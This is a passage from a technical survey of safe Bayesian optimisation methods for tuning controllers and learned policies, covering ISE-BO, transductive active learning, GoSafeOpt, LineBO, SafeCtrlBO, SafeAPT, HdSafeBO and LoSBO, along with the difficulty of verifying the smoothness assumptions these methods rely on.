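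ISE-BO computes a second score for how much a trial would reveal about the best return in the safe set, and tries the setting with the highest value on either score. It needs no grid, because a numerical optimiser can search over continuous values of a and z. This search has twice as many dimensions as the policy has parameters, so for larger problems the algorithm restricts it to a randomly chosen line. It also needs no Lipschitz constant, because it uses the band-only safety test from the drone experiments and keeps every setting that has ever passed.

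### What replaces the Lipschitz constant

Without a Lipschitz constant, the reachable set needs a new definition. A new setting is reachable in one step from a set S of safe settings if the model would classify it as safe given any collection of data that meets two conditions. The error bands must always have contained the true function, and they must now extend at most ε to each side of the mean throughout S. As before, repeating the step from the seed gives the whole reachable set.

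The definition avoids L, but the reach of a step then depends on the confidence multiplier. Take the earlier one-parameter example, with a squared exponential kernel of length-scale 0.2 and g = 1 at the seed, and suppose unlimited trials there have determined this value exactly. At a distance r from the seed, the model's mean is k(r) and its standard deviation is √(1 − k(r)²), which further trials at the seed cannot reduce. The certified region extends 0.094 from the seed with a multiplier of 2, 0.056 with 3.5, and 0.028 with 7. The Lipschitz rule with L = 10 reaches 0.1 in all three cases.

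In theory the multiplier grows with every trial, so when a search relies on the band alone, new settings can become harder to certify the longer it waits, although those already in the safe set stay there. The definition of the reachable set also includes arbitrarily large collections of data, for which the theoretical multiplier is arbitrarily large, so the set can shrink to little more than the seed. A constant multiplier, which most experiments use, avoids this problem, but the joint guarantee for a fixed function then no longer holds.

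The convergence theorem does not do without the grid either. The algorithm can search a continuous range, but the proof assumes a finite number of settings. If N_S of them are truly safe, then with probability at least 1 − δ the safe set contains the whole reachable set after N_S · N_ε trials. N_ε is the smallest N for which

β_N^(1/2) · η⁻¹(Cγ_N / N) ≤ ε,

where C depends on the noise and η is an increasing function:

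η(x) = ln 2 · exp(−c_1 M²/x) · [ 1 − √( σ² / (2c_1 x + σ²) ) ], with c_1 = 1/(π ln 2).

M is a limit on the size of the model's mean. The exponential makes η tiny for small x, because a trial gives almost no information about a setting whose safety is already nearly certain. The proof has to allow for this case, which makes the bound very large. With M = 1, σ = 0.1, ε = 0.1, a multiplier of 3.5 and an information gain of 10, N_ε is about 4.4 billion, compared with the 21,200 trials per stage in SafeOpt's proof.

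A second theorem covers the search for the optimum, using a simplified version of the score for the return. After (N_S + 1) · N_ε trials, the model's uncertainty at the reachable optimum is also small. The formula for N_ε differs slightly here but contains the same exponential.

ISE-BO performed about as well as SafeOpt on 50 random two-parameter problems and on a simulated pendulum. It had a clear advantage in four and six dimensions when the noise variance was ten times higher in one half of the parameter space than in the other. SafeOpt-like methods tried both halves about equally often, whereas ISE-BO takes the noise into account. ISE-BO also did better on a function that nearly touches the safety threshold between the seed and the optimum. SafeOpt got through this region efficiently only when the Lipschitz constant was neither too large nor too small.

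A simpler alternative is to optimise the return within the safe set and let the set grow as a side effect. This worked well when the same function was both return and constraint, because the edge of the safe set was then often a promising place to look for the optimum. It worked very poorly when the two functions were independent. The search therefore seems to need a separate reason to expand the safe set, though perhaps not StageOpt's full first stage.

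### Learning about settings that are off limits

Hübotter, Treven and colleagues (2024), in *Transductive Active Learning*, treat safe optimisation as a case of a more general problem, namely how to learn about one set of settings from measurements in another. The robot may measure only in the safe set S_n. The targets A_n are all settings that might still be safe and whose return might still be the best:

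A_n = { a : u_n^g(a) ≥ 0 and u_n^f(a) ≥ max l_n^f(a′) over all a′ in S_n }.

Because some targets lie inside the safe set and others outside it, a single rule can handle both optimisation and expansion. One version, ITL, tries the safe setting that gives the most information about the function values at all targets together. The other, VTL, tries the safe setting that minimises the sum of the model's variances at the targets. Neither expands towards settings that cannot be optimal according to the model, unless doing so also gives information about a target.

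The proof starts from the uncertainty at the targets. Let η_S²(a) be the variance that would remain at a if one knew the function exactly throughout S. It is zero inside S and usually positive outside. Hübotter and colleagues show that after n trials the model's variance at any target satisfies

σ_n²(a) ≤ η_S²(a) + C γ_{A,S}(n) / √n,

where C is a constant and γ_{A,S}(n) is the most that n measurements in S can reveal about the targets. The second term is the part that further trials can remove. For targets inside S the bound is stronger, with n in place of √n. SafeOpt's proof shows that the bands inside the safe set become narrow and then uses the Lipschitz constant to step outside. This proof bounds the uncertainty outside directly.

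Hübotter and colleagues' theorem on safe optimisation assumes that the return and the constraint have finite RKHS norms and that the noise is conditionally sub-Gaussian. Under these assumptions, every trial is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. If the removable part of the uncertainty shrinks to zero, then with probability at least 1 − δ there is also a finite trial n* after which the recommended policy is within ε of the best in the largest reachable safe set. The theorem needs no Lipschitz constant, but it gives no formula for n*. Hübotter and colleagues state that it extends to continuous domains.

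The supporting bounds also assume diminishing returns, meaning that a trial reveals less about the targets after other trials. This holds exactly for ITL when every permitted setting is a target, but may hold only approximately in safe optimisation. For instance, if the clearance at a target equals the difference between two independent clearances, measuring the second reveals more about the target once the first is known. The researchers also analyse weaker forms of the assumption.

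Rough functions cause another difficulty. For a fixed function, the error at a target is at most the multiplier times the sum of η_S(a) and the square root of the removable variance. Since the multiplier grows like √γ_n, the removable error shrinks at worst like γ_n/n^(1/4). With a squared exponential kernel, this rate goes to zero for any number of parameters. With a Matérn kernel, it is guaranteed to do so only for fewer than 2ν/3 parameters. The drone's kernel has ν = 3/2, so the guarantee would require fewer than one parameter. A small set of targets can improve the rate by making γ_{A,S} much smaller than γ_n. The growing multiplier also applies to η_S(a), which no safe trial can reduce, so waiting longer can increase this part of the error bound, a problem this approach shares with ISE-BO.

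In tests on two synthetic problems and a quadcopter controller, ITL and VTL broke no constraints and did at least as well as SafeOpt and ISE (the exploration part of ISE-BO). The comparison included a version of SafeOpt that had the true Lipschitz constants. VTL was slightly better than ITL, probably because expansion depends on the variance at individual settings.

### Crossing to a second safe island

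All these methods certify a policy before running it, so they stay within the region that safe steps can reach from the seed. In the earlier example with eleven gains, the reachable optimum had a return of 4, while a second safe island beyond the unsafe gain of 0.6 had returns of up to 10. *GoSafe* (2021) and its successor *GoSafeOpt* (2022) reach such islands by running policies they have not certified. They monitor the machine's state during the run and switch to a backup policy known to be safe if the machine enters an unfamiliar state.

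For this to work, safety must depend on the states that the machine passes through. GoSafeOpt assumes that each constraint is the lowest value of some function ḡ of the state x along the run:

g(a, x_0) = min over t of ḡ(x(t)), starting from x_0 under policy a.

The robot's smallest distance to the pillar fits this form, but an average tracking error does not, because a backup that takes over halfway cannot undo the errors already made.

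Every safe run provides a backup policy for each state it passes through. If a safe policy a_s once took the robot through state x_s, and the robot later reaches x_s under a different policy, switching to a_s makes it follow the rest of the earlier path. The lowest clearance on that remaining part cannot be below the lowest on the whole path. This argument requires that the measured state contains everything that determines the robot's future motion, and that the same state and policy always lead to the same path, so a gust of wind after the switch would invalidate it.

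The robot will rarely arrive at exactly the same state, so the method also needs a Lipschitz constant L_x for how much the backup's lowest clearance can change with its starting state. It also needs a limit Ξ on how far the state can move between two measurements. The new policy may continue as long as some stored pair (a_s, x_s) satisfies

l_n(a_s) ≥ L_x ( ‖x − x_s‖ + Ξ ),

for every constraint, where l_n(a_s) is the lower bound on the constraint for policy a_s. If no pair does, the best available backup takes over.

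Safety follows from this margin. The state can move at most Ξ between measurements. So if the condition holds at one measurement, the backup a_s would still have a lowest clearance of at least l_n(a_s) − L_x(‖x − x_s‖ + Ξ) ≥ 0 at every moment up to and including the next. The robot's current clearance is at least as large, so it has not hit anything. If the condition fails at the next measurement, there is still time to switch to the backup. The error bands hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and when they do, the constraints hold throughout every run, including those that end in a takeover.

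The two algorithms store their backups differently. GoSafe adds the starting state to the inputs of the Gaussian process, so the model has one dimension for each policy parameter and each state variable. A robot arm with seven joints has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, which is far too many for a grid. GoSafeOpt models only the policy parameters and keeps a list of the states visited in safe runs. In a demonstration on a robot arm that GoSafe could not handle, GoSafeOpt reportedly outperformed competing safe methods.

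### When the takeover comes early enough

The more often the robot measures its state, the farther it can explore. Suppose the state is just the robot's position, and a backup policy guarantees a clearance of 0.3 m from a stored state, which can fall by up to 2 m for each metre the starting point moves. At 0.5 m/s and ten measurements per second, the robot moves 0.05 m between measurements, so a new policy may take it up to 0.3/2 − 0.05 = 0.10 m from the stored state.

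With two measurements per second, Ξ rises to 0.25 m. The condition then fails even at the stored state, and the backup takes over immediately. In this example, exploration becomes impossible once the measurements are more than 0.3 seconds apart. Sparse measurements therefore limit how far the search gets but do not make it unsafe, as long as Ξ is correct.

If Ξ is too small, the robot can collide. Suppose the engineer assumed Ξ = 0.05 m, the robot is 0.10 m from the nearest stored state, and one measurement fails to arrive. By the next one, the robot may be 0.20 m away, where the guaranteed clearance is 0.3 − 2 × 0.20 = −0.1 m. Any delay in switching controllers has the same effect, so Ξ has to cover it too. A sensor that reports the wrong position is also dangerous, because the rule compares the measured state with the stored ones. The confidence level 1 − δ does not account for any of these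 risks.

If a run finishes without triggering a backup, its parameters become a new seed, and the ordinary safe search continues from there. By the global-optimality theorem, GoSafeOpt gets within ε of the global optimum after a finite number of trials, with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem also assumes that GoSafeOpt can discover the region containing the optimum, which requires at least one policy in that region to be able to run from start to finish without triggering a backup.

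Whether the robot can discover its second island therefore depends on the paths that those gains produce. If gains between 0.7 and 1.0 steer it past the pillar on the same side as before and close to earlier paths, one of these runs can finish and the search can then find the return of 10. If they steer it past the other side, the robot soon leaves the states that its backups cover, and every attempt ends in a takeover. Further safe runs from the first island may add backups and make an aborted policy worth another attempt. But if no known safe policy passes near the other side of the pillar, the robot cannot complete a run with the better gains, even though they are safe.

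## From a few controller gains to learned policies (2019–2024)

The machines in the previous sections had only a few parameters to tune. A small neural network policy has hundreds of weights, and SafeOpt barely gets beyond its safe seed when tuning them.

SafeOpt searches a grid of parameter settings, and the grid's size grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten points per axis, two parameters give 100 settings, six give a million and 20 give 10²⁰. With 20 parameters, a computer that checks a billion settings per second would need about 3,200 years to update the safe set once.

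Ten points per axis may also be too few. On a range from 0 to 1 they lie 0.11 apart, but in the earlier one-parameter example even exact knowledge of the seed certified only points within 0.1 of it, so no neighbour on such a grid would enter the safe set. Replacing the grid with random candidates does not help, because in many dimensions hardly any of them fall close to the seed.

| | 2 parameters | 6 parameters | 20 parameters |
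|---|---|---|---|
| Grid settings, 10 per axis | 100 | 1 million | 10²⁰ |
| Share of the range within 0.1 of the seed | 3.1% | 0.0005% | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ % |
| Trials after which n exceeds (ln n)^(d+1) | 93 | 2.1 billion | 4 × 10⁴¹ |

The last row uses the earlier bound on the information gain for the squared exponential kernel, leaving out constants. The theory cannot show that SafeOpt's bands become narrow until the number of trials n exceeds this bound. That takes 93 trials with two parameters, but with 20 it takes more than any machine could run.

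Another problem is that the kernel treats two policies as similar if their parameters are close, which is reasonable for controller gains but not for network weights. Swapping two hidden units together with their weights can move the weight vector a long way without changing the network's behaviour. The units in a layer of ten can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, and the Gaussian process would treat most of these orderings as unrelated policies.

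Moving a policy's weights the same distance can also change its output by different amounts. Suppose 100 hidden units each have an activation of 1. Changing one output weight by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1. Changing all 100 weights by 0.01 moves the weight vector the same distance but changes the output by 1. A single length-scale has to be short enough for the most sensitive direction, so a trial gives little information about other policies, even in less sensitive directions.

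Methods that model the machine's dynamics avoid comparing weights but need different guarantees. The methods below keep safe Bayesian optimisation and simplify the space it searches.

### One line at a time

Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2019) present LineBO in *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces*. The algorithm repeatedly draws a line through the best setting found so far and runs Bayesian optimisation along it. The line's direction can be random, parallel to one parameter axis, or an estimate of where the return rises fastest. One Gaussian process can cover the whole space, so the search along each line can use data from earlier ones.

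In the safe version, SafeLineBO, SafeOpt searches each line. A fine grid on a line is small however many parameters the policy has.

The safety part of SafeOpt's theorem still applies under the same assumptions, because a confidence band that holds at every setting also holds on every line. The band's multiplier can also stay moderate, because it can be calculated from the information actually gained, and several lines together never give more information than the sum of what each gives alone. The multiplier therefore depends on how many lines the search has tried and need not grow exponentially with the number of parameters.

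The guarantee of near-optimality does not carry over in general. Without constraints and with random directions, Kirschner and colleagues prove that after K lines, with probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in return is at most of order

(ln(1/δ)/K)^(2/(d_e − 1)) + ε,

where ε is the accuracy of the search on each line and d_e is the effective dimension, the number of independent directions in which the return actually varies. Halving the first term takes 1.4 times as many lines for d_e = 2, 5.7 times as many for d_e = 6 and 724 times as many for d_e = 20. Because the rate depends on d_e, parameters that have no effect do not slow the search down, and the user does not need to know which ones they are.

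Progress is much faster near a peak where the return curves downwards in every direction. If the steepest curvature there is c times the gentlest, each line search multiplies the expected shortfall by at most 1 − 1/(cd), apart from a remainder of up to cdε. With c = 10, halving the shortfall, leaving aside the remainder, takes at most 14 line searches for two parameters and 139 for 20. With 20 parameters, though, the remainder can be 200 times the accuracy of a single line search.

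Under safety constraints, a single line search can reach the optimum only if the line from the current setting to the optimum stays inside the safe set. This always holds if the safe set is convex, but it can fail if the set is U-shaped. Kirschner and colleagues give a U-shaped safe set as a case that SafeOpt solves and LineBO does not. If the seed lies in one arm of the U and the optimum in the other, the search may first have to pass through settings with a lower return. LineBO starts each line from the best setting found so far, so it does not continue the search from those lower-return settings.

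### Tuning a free-electron laser

Kirschner and colleagues tested the method on the Swiss Free Electron Laser, which accelerates electrons to produce short X-ray pulses. Operators must regularly retune it to keep the pulse energy high. Some settings cause electron losses. Krause (2021) explains in *Safe and Efficient Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that the resulting radiation can demagnetise the undulators, the magnets that make the beam emit X-rays. Operators then have to replace the undulators.

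Experts selected between 5 and 40 parameters for the tests. The machine runs at 25 pulses per second, and each trial averaged ten measurements. In the first test, the researchers detuned the laser and ran LineBO and Nelder–Mead, a standard search method at accelerators, twice each from the same starting point. LineBO improved faster and reached a higher pulse energy. In another test, about 600 trials in 15 minutes beat the experts' previous setting. The researchers also report one successful run with 40 parameters.

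SafeLineBO kept to its safety constraint, but this was only a lower limit on the pulse energy because the researchers could not use the electron loss monitors at the time for technical reasons. Falling below the energy limit would interrupt the work of the laser's users, while electron losses could damage the machine. The experiment shows that the search scales to many parameters when trials are easy to run, but it did not test protection against electron losses, the more serious hazard.

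### Functions that split into parts

Hundreds of trials are too many for most robots and motors. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, aim at controllers with about 6 to 20 parameters and model each function as a sum of simpler ones. The simplest version of their kernel has one term per parameter:

k(a, a′) = Σ σ_j² exp( −(a_j − a′_j)²/(2ℓ_j²) ), with the sum running over j = 1, …, d.

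Each parameter has its own length-scale ℓ_j and variance σ_j². Further terms can represent interactions between pairs or larger groups of parameters.

If the kernel has M terms that each involve q parameters, the information gain grows no faster than M(ln n)^(q+1). With 20 parameters and one term for each, this is 20(ln n)², which falls below n after about 940 trials, compared with 4 × 10⁴¹ for a single term involving all 20 parameters.

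This adds the assumption that the return and the constraints are sums of such parts. Suppose the robot that drives past the pillar clears it by 0.5 m with both gains low, and by 0.4 m with only one of them high. A model with one term per gain then predicts a clearance of 0.4 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3 m with both gains high. If the three measurements are accurate, the error band around this prediction is very narrow, although the robot has never tried the combination. If the two high gains together make the robot unstable, the model will classify an unsafe setting as safe.

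The algorithm, SafeCtrlBO, has the same two stages as StageOpt. For the expansion stage, Wang and colleagues prove that every band in the reachable region is at most ε wide, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

t* = ∏ ⌈ σ_f √d W_j / (ℓ_j ε_σ) ⌉ trials, where ε_σ² = (ε/(2β^(1/2)))² − ρ².

The product runs over all d parameters. W_j is the width of the reachable region along parameter j, σ_f is the prior standard deviation of each term, and ρ is the uncertainty that remains at a setting after a trial because of noise. The theorem also assumes, without proof, that the algorithm's trials cover the reachable region finely enough.

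The budget is 245,000 trials for two parameters, 4 × 10¹⁷ for six and 8 × 10⁶³ for 20, assuming a region five length-scales wide along each parameter, σ_f = 1, ε = 0.1, a multiplier of 3.5 and no remaining noise. The bound still grows exponentially with the number of parameters despite the additive kernel, because the proof covers the whole region as if the function had no additive structure. If the function is a sum of one term per parameter, its values along each axis through a single setting determine it everywhere, which means far fewer trials could be enough.

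SafeCtrlBO also saves computing time by trying the most uncertain setting on the boundary of the safe set instead of searching for expanders. Wang and colleagues show that this is equivalent to searching the outer part of the safe set if the model's uncertainty always increases towards the boundary. That condition may not hold once there are several measurements.

They tested the algorithm on an electric motor with three coupled control loops and six gains. Over five runs of 100 trials, the best performance score rose from 11.7 for the initial controller to 28.8. The best competing method, a variant of StageOpt, reached 23.7. The kernel included interactions of every order up to six, so the experiment did not test whether a simpler sum would have been accurate enough.

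SafeCtrlBO broke a threshold 39 times in the five runs. Wang and colleagues report that most of these violations were of the performance threshold and fewer were of the limit on steady-state error. They report no violation of the limit on control energy, which protects the hardware. The joint guarantee, however, applies equally to every constraint. Unless measurement noise explains the violations, the error bands must have failed in at least one run.

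### Learning in simulation and choosing on the robot

*SafeAPT* (Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) generates a large collection of policies in simulation, then uses safe Bayesian optimisation to choose among them according to what they do, instead of searching the network weights on the robot. For a robot arm that hits a hockey puck, for instance, each policy has 119 parameters, but the search space is the two-dimensional position where the puck stops.

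The collection comes from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that divides the possible outcomes into cells and keeps one policy per cell. It repeatedly takes a stored policy, makes small random changes to its parameters, and simulates the new policy under several conditions, such as different levels of friction. The average outcome determines the new policy's cell, and the new policy replaces the one stored there if its worst safety score across the conditions is higher.

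On the robot, SafeAPT fits one Gaussian process to the return and one to the safety score. Both take the outcome x as their input and use the simulated values as their prior mean. If the puck stops closer to the edge of the table than in simulation, the model lowers its safety prediction for similar outcomes as well. A policy is a candidate only if

μ(x) − κσ(x) ≥ λ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the model for the safety score, λ is the lowest acceptable score, and the user chooses κ. Among the candidates, SafeAPT tries the one with the largest expected improvement in return. It needs no safe seed, so the safety of the first trial depends on the simulation and the chosen prior uncertainty.

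In one simulated task, a lander had to learn to hover 100 m above an asteroid without dropping below 40 m, with the strength of gravity unknown. It hovered at about 200 m on its first trial, then gradually moved lower. The other simulated tasks were the hockey shot and steering a jointed arm past unsafe regions with a neural network of 204 parameters. Kaushik and colleagues also ran the hockey task on a real robot arm.

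The experiments compared SafeAPT with two reduced versions of itself and with constrained Bayesian optimisation applied directly to the policy parameters. The table gives the average number of safety violations per session. The simulated tasks each had 15 sessions of 20 trials, and the real task had eight sessions of 15 trials.

| Method | Lander | Jointed arm | Simulated hockey | Real hockey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
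| SafeAPT | 0 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0 |
| SafeAPT without the learned safety model | 2.20 | 0.93 | 15.73 | 4.4 |
| SafeAPT with one simulated condition | 2.0 | 1.13 | 0.73 | 3.0 |
| Constrained optimisation of the parameters | 1.13 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.72 |

On the real robot, SafeAPT reached an average return of 0.97 out of a possible 1. The version without the safety model reached 0.89 before its first violation, the version with one simulated condition 0.79, and constrained optimisation 0.43. Each trial took nine seconds, so a session involved little more than two minutes of robot motion.

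Kaushik and colleagues prove that each policy they try violates the limit with probability at most Φ(−κ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For κ = 2 this is 2.3%. This per-trial guarantee assumes that the Gaussian process gives the correct mean and variance of the safety score. They don't prove a guarantee for the safety of a whole session or for how close the chosen policy is to the best one.

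A SafeOpt-style joint guarantee would need a bound on the norm of the difference between the real and simulated safety scores, with that difference treated as a function of the outcome. Two policies with neighbouring outcomes can have very different weights, so the difference may change abruptly from one cell to the next. Some bound exists because the collection is finite, but it could be large and cannot be determined from the simulation.

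The experiments are consistent with the weaker guarantee. For the jointed arm, the mean of 0.33 and the published standard deviation of 0.47 fit one violation in each of five sessions and none in the other ten, which would mean a third of the sessions were unsafe at some point. Eight sessions without a violation on the real robot are encouraging, but at 95% confidence they only rule out a failure rate above about 31% per session.

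SafeAPT can only choose from its stored policies, which may not include one that is close to optimal if the cells are too large. Kaushik and colleagues suggest refining the chosen policy afterwards by running SafeOpt directly on its parameters. For a network with 204 weights, this would bring back the dimension problem.

### Accepting settings by the upper bound

HdSafeBO, the algorithm in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, makes the safety test itself less strict. It can accept a setting when only the upper edge of the band is safe:

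μ(a) + bσ(a) ≥ 0, with b > 0.

Suppose the model predicts a clearance of −0.3 m with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. With b = 2, the upper edge is 0.1 m, so HdSafeBO may try the setting even though the model gives it only a 6.7% chance of being safe. This looser test lets the search reach separate safe regions without a chain of certified steps between them.

If the constraint function is a random draw from the model, its value at setting a is normally distributed, and each accepted setting is safe with probability at least α = 1 − Φ(b). Requiring 95% gives b = −1.64, which is the usual lower-bound test. The guaranteed probability falls to 50% at b = 0 and 2.3% at b = 2. The paper's experiments used b = 2 except when testing the effect of b, so the formal guarantee allowed a risk of violation of up to 97.7% on each trial.

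A second result limits the expected sum of all violations, V_N = Σ max(0, −g(a_n)), over N trials:

E[V_N] ≤ (1 − α) √( C_1 N β_N γ_N ).

The bound on total violation holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where β_N comes from the earlier band for a function drawn at random and C_1 is the same constant as in SafeOpt's trial bound. The average violation per trial shrinks towards zero if γ_N grows slowly enough. But the total is the same for one collision 50 cm deep as for five 10 cm deep, and the bound is loose for short sessions. With 1,000 candidates, δ = 0.05, σ = 0.1, an information gain of 10 and b = 2, the bound after 100 trials is 255 prior standard deviations, or 2.5 per trial. The paper does not bound how far the final policy is from the optimum.

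HdSafeBO handles many parameters by mapping them to a smaller space and searching only a box around the best safe setting so far. The box grows after a series of successes and shrinks after a series of failures. The per-trial guarantee still holds after the mapping if the mapping preserves distances exactly and the kernel depends only on distance. The mappings in the experiments preserved distances only approximately, and the paper warns that an imperfect mapping could lead to unsafe trials.

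The first test used random functions with 1,000 parameters, of which 40 mattered. SafeOpt failed to expand its safe set. After 500 evaluations, including 200 initial ones, HdSafeBO had found a best value of 3.96, compared with 3.07 for LineBO, the best competitor. HdSafeBO's settings were safe 81% of the time, compared with 77–78% for the other methods, and its violations summed to 27.4, compared with 36.6–39.6. The safety threshold was −0.75, so if the functions had unit variance, about 77% of randomly chosen settings would have been safe, only slightly less than HdSafeBO's 81%.

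In the second test, a simulated human hand with 55 muscles had to turn a bottle upright and hold it. The policy was a linear rule with 3,575 parameters, which the researchers reduced to 325. None of the competing methods made progress on the full set of parameters. On the reduced set, those that achieved a positive return learned more slowly than HdSafeBO and tried more unsafe settings. Changing b from 0 to 16 made little difference. At b = 16 the safety test excludes almost nothing, so the safety probably came largely from searching close to settings already known to be safe.

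The researchers then used HdSafeBO to choose spinal cord stimulation settings that would activate one leg muscle group at a time in a paraplegic patient. After 132 initial trials with standard settings, the patient underwent 504 more over a month. The algorithm chose the settings for 441 of these, and the therapist chose the rest. Control improved for seven of the eight target muscle groups. The patient and therapists rated three of the algorithm's choices as unsafe because they caused large leg movements, though none caused pain or injury.

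Those three choices are 0.7% of the algorithm's trials, far below the 97.7% that its guarantee allowed. The researchers restricted the search to electrode configurations consistent with clinical experience, and they caution that HdSafeBO may make more unsafe choices on a completely unexplored problem.

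## Whether the smoothness assumptions can be checked (2024–2025)

SafeOpt's error bands are guaranteed to hold only if the engineer starts with a valid upper limit B on the constraint function's norm. Fiedler and colleagues concluded that, as far as they know, nobody can currently derive B from realistic knowledge about a machine.

### From engineering knowledge to a norm

Mathematicians have several formulas for the norm. For many kernels it is a weighted integral over the function's frequencies, and for others a weighted sum of squared coefficients. It is also the largest value in a family of lower bounds, each computed from the function's values at finitely many settings. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed these formulas and found none that gives an upper bound from the kind of knowledge engineers have. An engineer may know that the motors saturate at a certain torque, or that high gains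 make the robot oscillate, but neither fact yields a value for B. Formulas based on finitely many settings generally give only lower bounds, and they need exact function values instead of noisy measurements.

This gap matters more for SafeOpt than for other uses of kernels, because SafeOpt needs the value of the function's norm. The theory of support vector machines, for example, assumes that the target function has a finite norm, but the algorithm never uses the norm's value.

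Even assuming a finite norm is more restrictive than it looks. Many kernels can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but the function itself may still have no finite norm. The norms of its approximations then grow without limit as the error shrinks, so a close approximation does not provide a usable B.

In practice, researchers have replaced the theoretical multiplier with a constant, usually 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used such a heuristic, which in general voids the safety guarantee.

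### How often wrong bands led to unsafe trials

To measure the effect, Fiedler and colleagues needed functions with a known norm. They generated some by adding up copies of the kernel with random centres and weights, and others by adding up randomly weighted basis functions of the RKHS. They then rescaled each sum to a norm of 10. The second method gives bumpier functions, which are harder for the error bands to contain.

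The first experiment tested the bands alone, on 100 functions of one parameter. For each function, the researchers generated 10,000 data sets of 100 noisy measurements at random settings, then checked whether a band with a multiplier of 2 contained the whole function. Across the functions, the band failed on an average of 2,727 of the 10,000 data sets. The standard deviation was 3,882, close to the largest possible for this average, so the band must have failed nearly always for some functions and hardly ever for others.

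A failed band does not always cause an unsafe trial, since it may fail where the function is far above the safety threshold. The researchers therefore also ran the full algorithm, with 20 trials per run and 10,000 runs on each of 100 functions. They compared two versions of SafeOpt. One used a constant multiplier of 2, and the other, which they call Real-β-SafeOpt, used the valid band derived from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis. They ran Real-β-SafeOpt with δ = 0.01 and three values of B: the correct value of 10, one too small and one too large. The table also includes their alternative, LoSBO, which does not need B.

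| Method | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, all functions | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, multiplier 2 | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 2.5 | 3.16% | 0.86% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 10 | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, B = 20 | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

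Final performance shows where the recommended setting lies between the safety threshold (0%) and the function's maximum (100%).

With B = 2.5, the average share of unsafe runs across functions is below the permitted 1%, but on the worst function it is 13 times higher than permitted. SafeOpt's theorem covers each fixed function separately, so the worst function is the relevant test.

The correct B prevented all violations, but in 30% of runs the search never started. Doubling B raised this share to 68%. The multiplier is always at least B, so with the correct B it was at least 10. With a prior variance of 1 and the noise variance of 0.01 that the researchers gave the model, the first measurement leaves a standard deviation of about 0.1 at the seed, so the band still extends at least about 1.0 below the mean. A large B chosen as a precaution can therefore prevent the search altogether, and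 without a way to calculate the norm, nobody can tell which values are too large.

Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulated machines (*Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, 2025). They trained neural network policies by reinforcement learning, changed the simulated conditions, for example by adding wind, and then used SafeOpt to tune a constant correction to the policy's actions. Assuming a small norm led to frequent violations, including crashes of a lunar lander, while assuming a large one mostly made exploration too cautious or stopped it early.

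Fiedler and colleagues gave SafeOpt an advantage in these tests by supplying a valid Lipschitz constant, computed from the true function. They did not test the version popular in robotics, which uses no Lipschitz constant.

### Wrong kernel settings

A value of B that is correct for one kernel can be wrong for another. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues drew functions from a Matérn kernel but gave the model a length-scale four times too long, which corresponds to smoother functions than the ones they drew. They report violations in 12.57% of all runs, and in 943 of 10,000 runs (9.43%) for the worst function. The worst function can't have a lower violation rate than the average, so one of these figures must be wrong, but both are far above the permitted 1%.

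The formula for the norm in terms of frequencies explains the failures. For one parameter and a Matérn kernel with ν = 3/2, quadrupling the length-scale multiplies the weight on the highest frequencies by 4³ = 64, and so can multiply the norm by up to 8. A function with a norm of 10 under the right kernel could therefore need a B of up to 80 under the wrong one. The effect can be worse with the squared exponential kernel. A single bump with the shape of the kernel has no finite norm once the model's length-scale is at least √2 times the bump's, because the norm then weights high frequencies more heavily than the bump's smoothness can offset.

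A length-scale five times too short also reduced performance, and by more than one that was four times too long. Choosing the wrong kernel family made almost no difference as long as the length-scale was right.

The same error has caused violations on hardware. Wischnewski and colleagues (2019), cited in Stenger and colleagues' review of 110 hardware studies, reported that wrong kernel settings caused safety violations in autonomous racing. For ordinary Bayesian optimisation, the review recommends refitting the length-scale within a plausible range. It lists eight safe-tuning papers, including the first drone experiment, that instead fixed the settings in advance, most commonly with a rough Matérn kernel and short length-scales. It adds that it is not always clear how to choose these settings for a truly unknown function.

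According to the review, most practical applications of safe tuning also use a constant multiplier. Stenger and colleagues still see some value in this heuristic because it can produce cautious behaviour even without a guarantee. Of the 110 studies, 57 used the basic method, with no extension for safety or any other purpose. The advanced variants have so far appeared mainly on laboratory demonstrators.

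### Safety from a slope and a noise limit

Fiedler and colleagues argue that safety should rest only on assumptions that an engineer can interpret and judge. Their algorithm, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), assumes only a Lipschitz constant L and a hard limit E on the measurement noise. It still uses the Gaussian process to choose trials, but not to decide which are safe.

The rule follows in two steps. A trial at a_n gives the reading y_n = g(a_n) + ω_n. If the noise never exceeds E in size, then g(a_n) ≥ y_n − E. The function can fall by at most L‖a_n − a′‖ on the way to another setting a′, so

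g(a′) ≥ g(a_n) − L‖a_n − a′‖ ≥ y_n − E − L‖a_n − a′‖.

If the right-hand side is at least zero, a′ is safe. LoSBO therefore updates its safe set by

S_{n+1} = S_n ∪ { a′ ∈ A : y_n − E − L‖a_n − a′‖ ≥ 0 }.

If L is 2 m per unit of gain, as before, and the sensor error is at most 0.1 m, a reading of 0.6 m for the robot driving past the pillar certifies every gain within 0.25 of the tested one as safe.

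If L and E are valid and the seed is safe, every trial is certain to be safe, so the guarantee has no δ. It holds for any kernel and any multiplier, so the engineer can change both during the session to improve the search. It also covers functions with kinks, such as the robot's clearance, for which no finite B may exist. Fiedler and colleagues note that the same proof works if the noise limit varies between settings, or if a different increasing function of distance replaces L‖a_n − a′‖.

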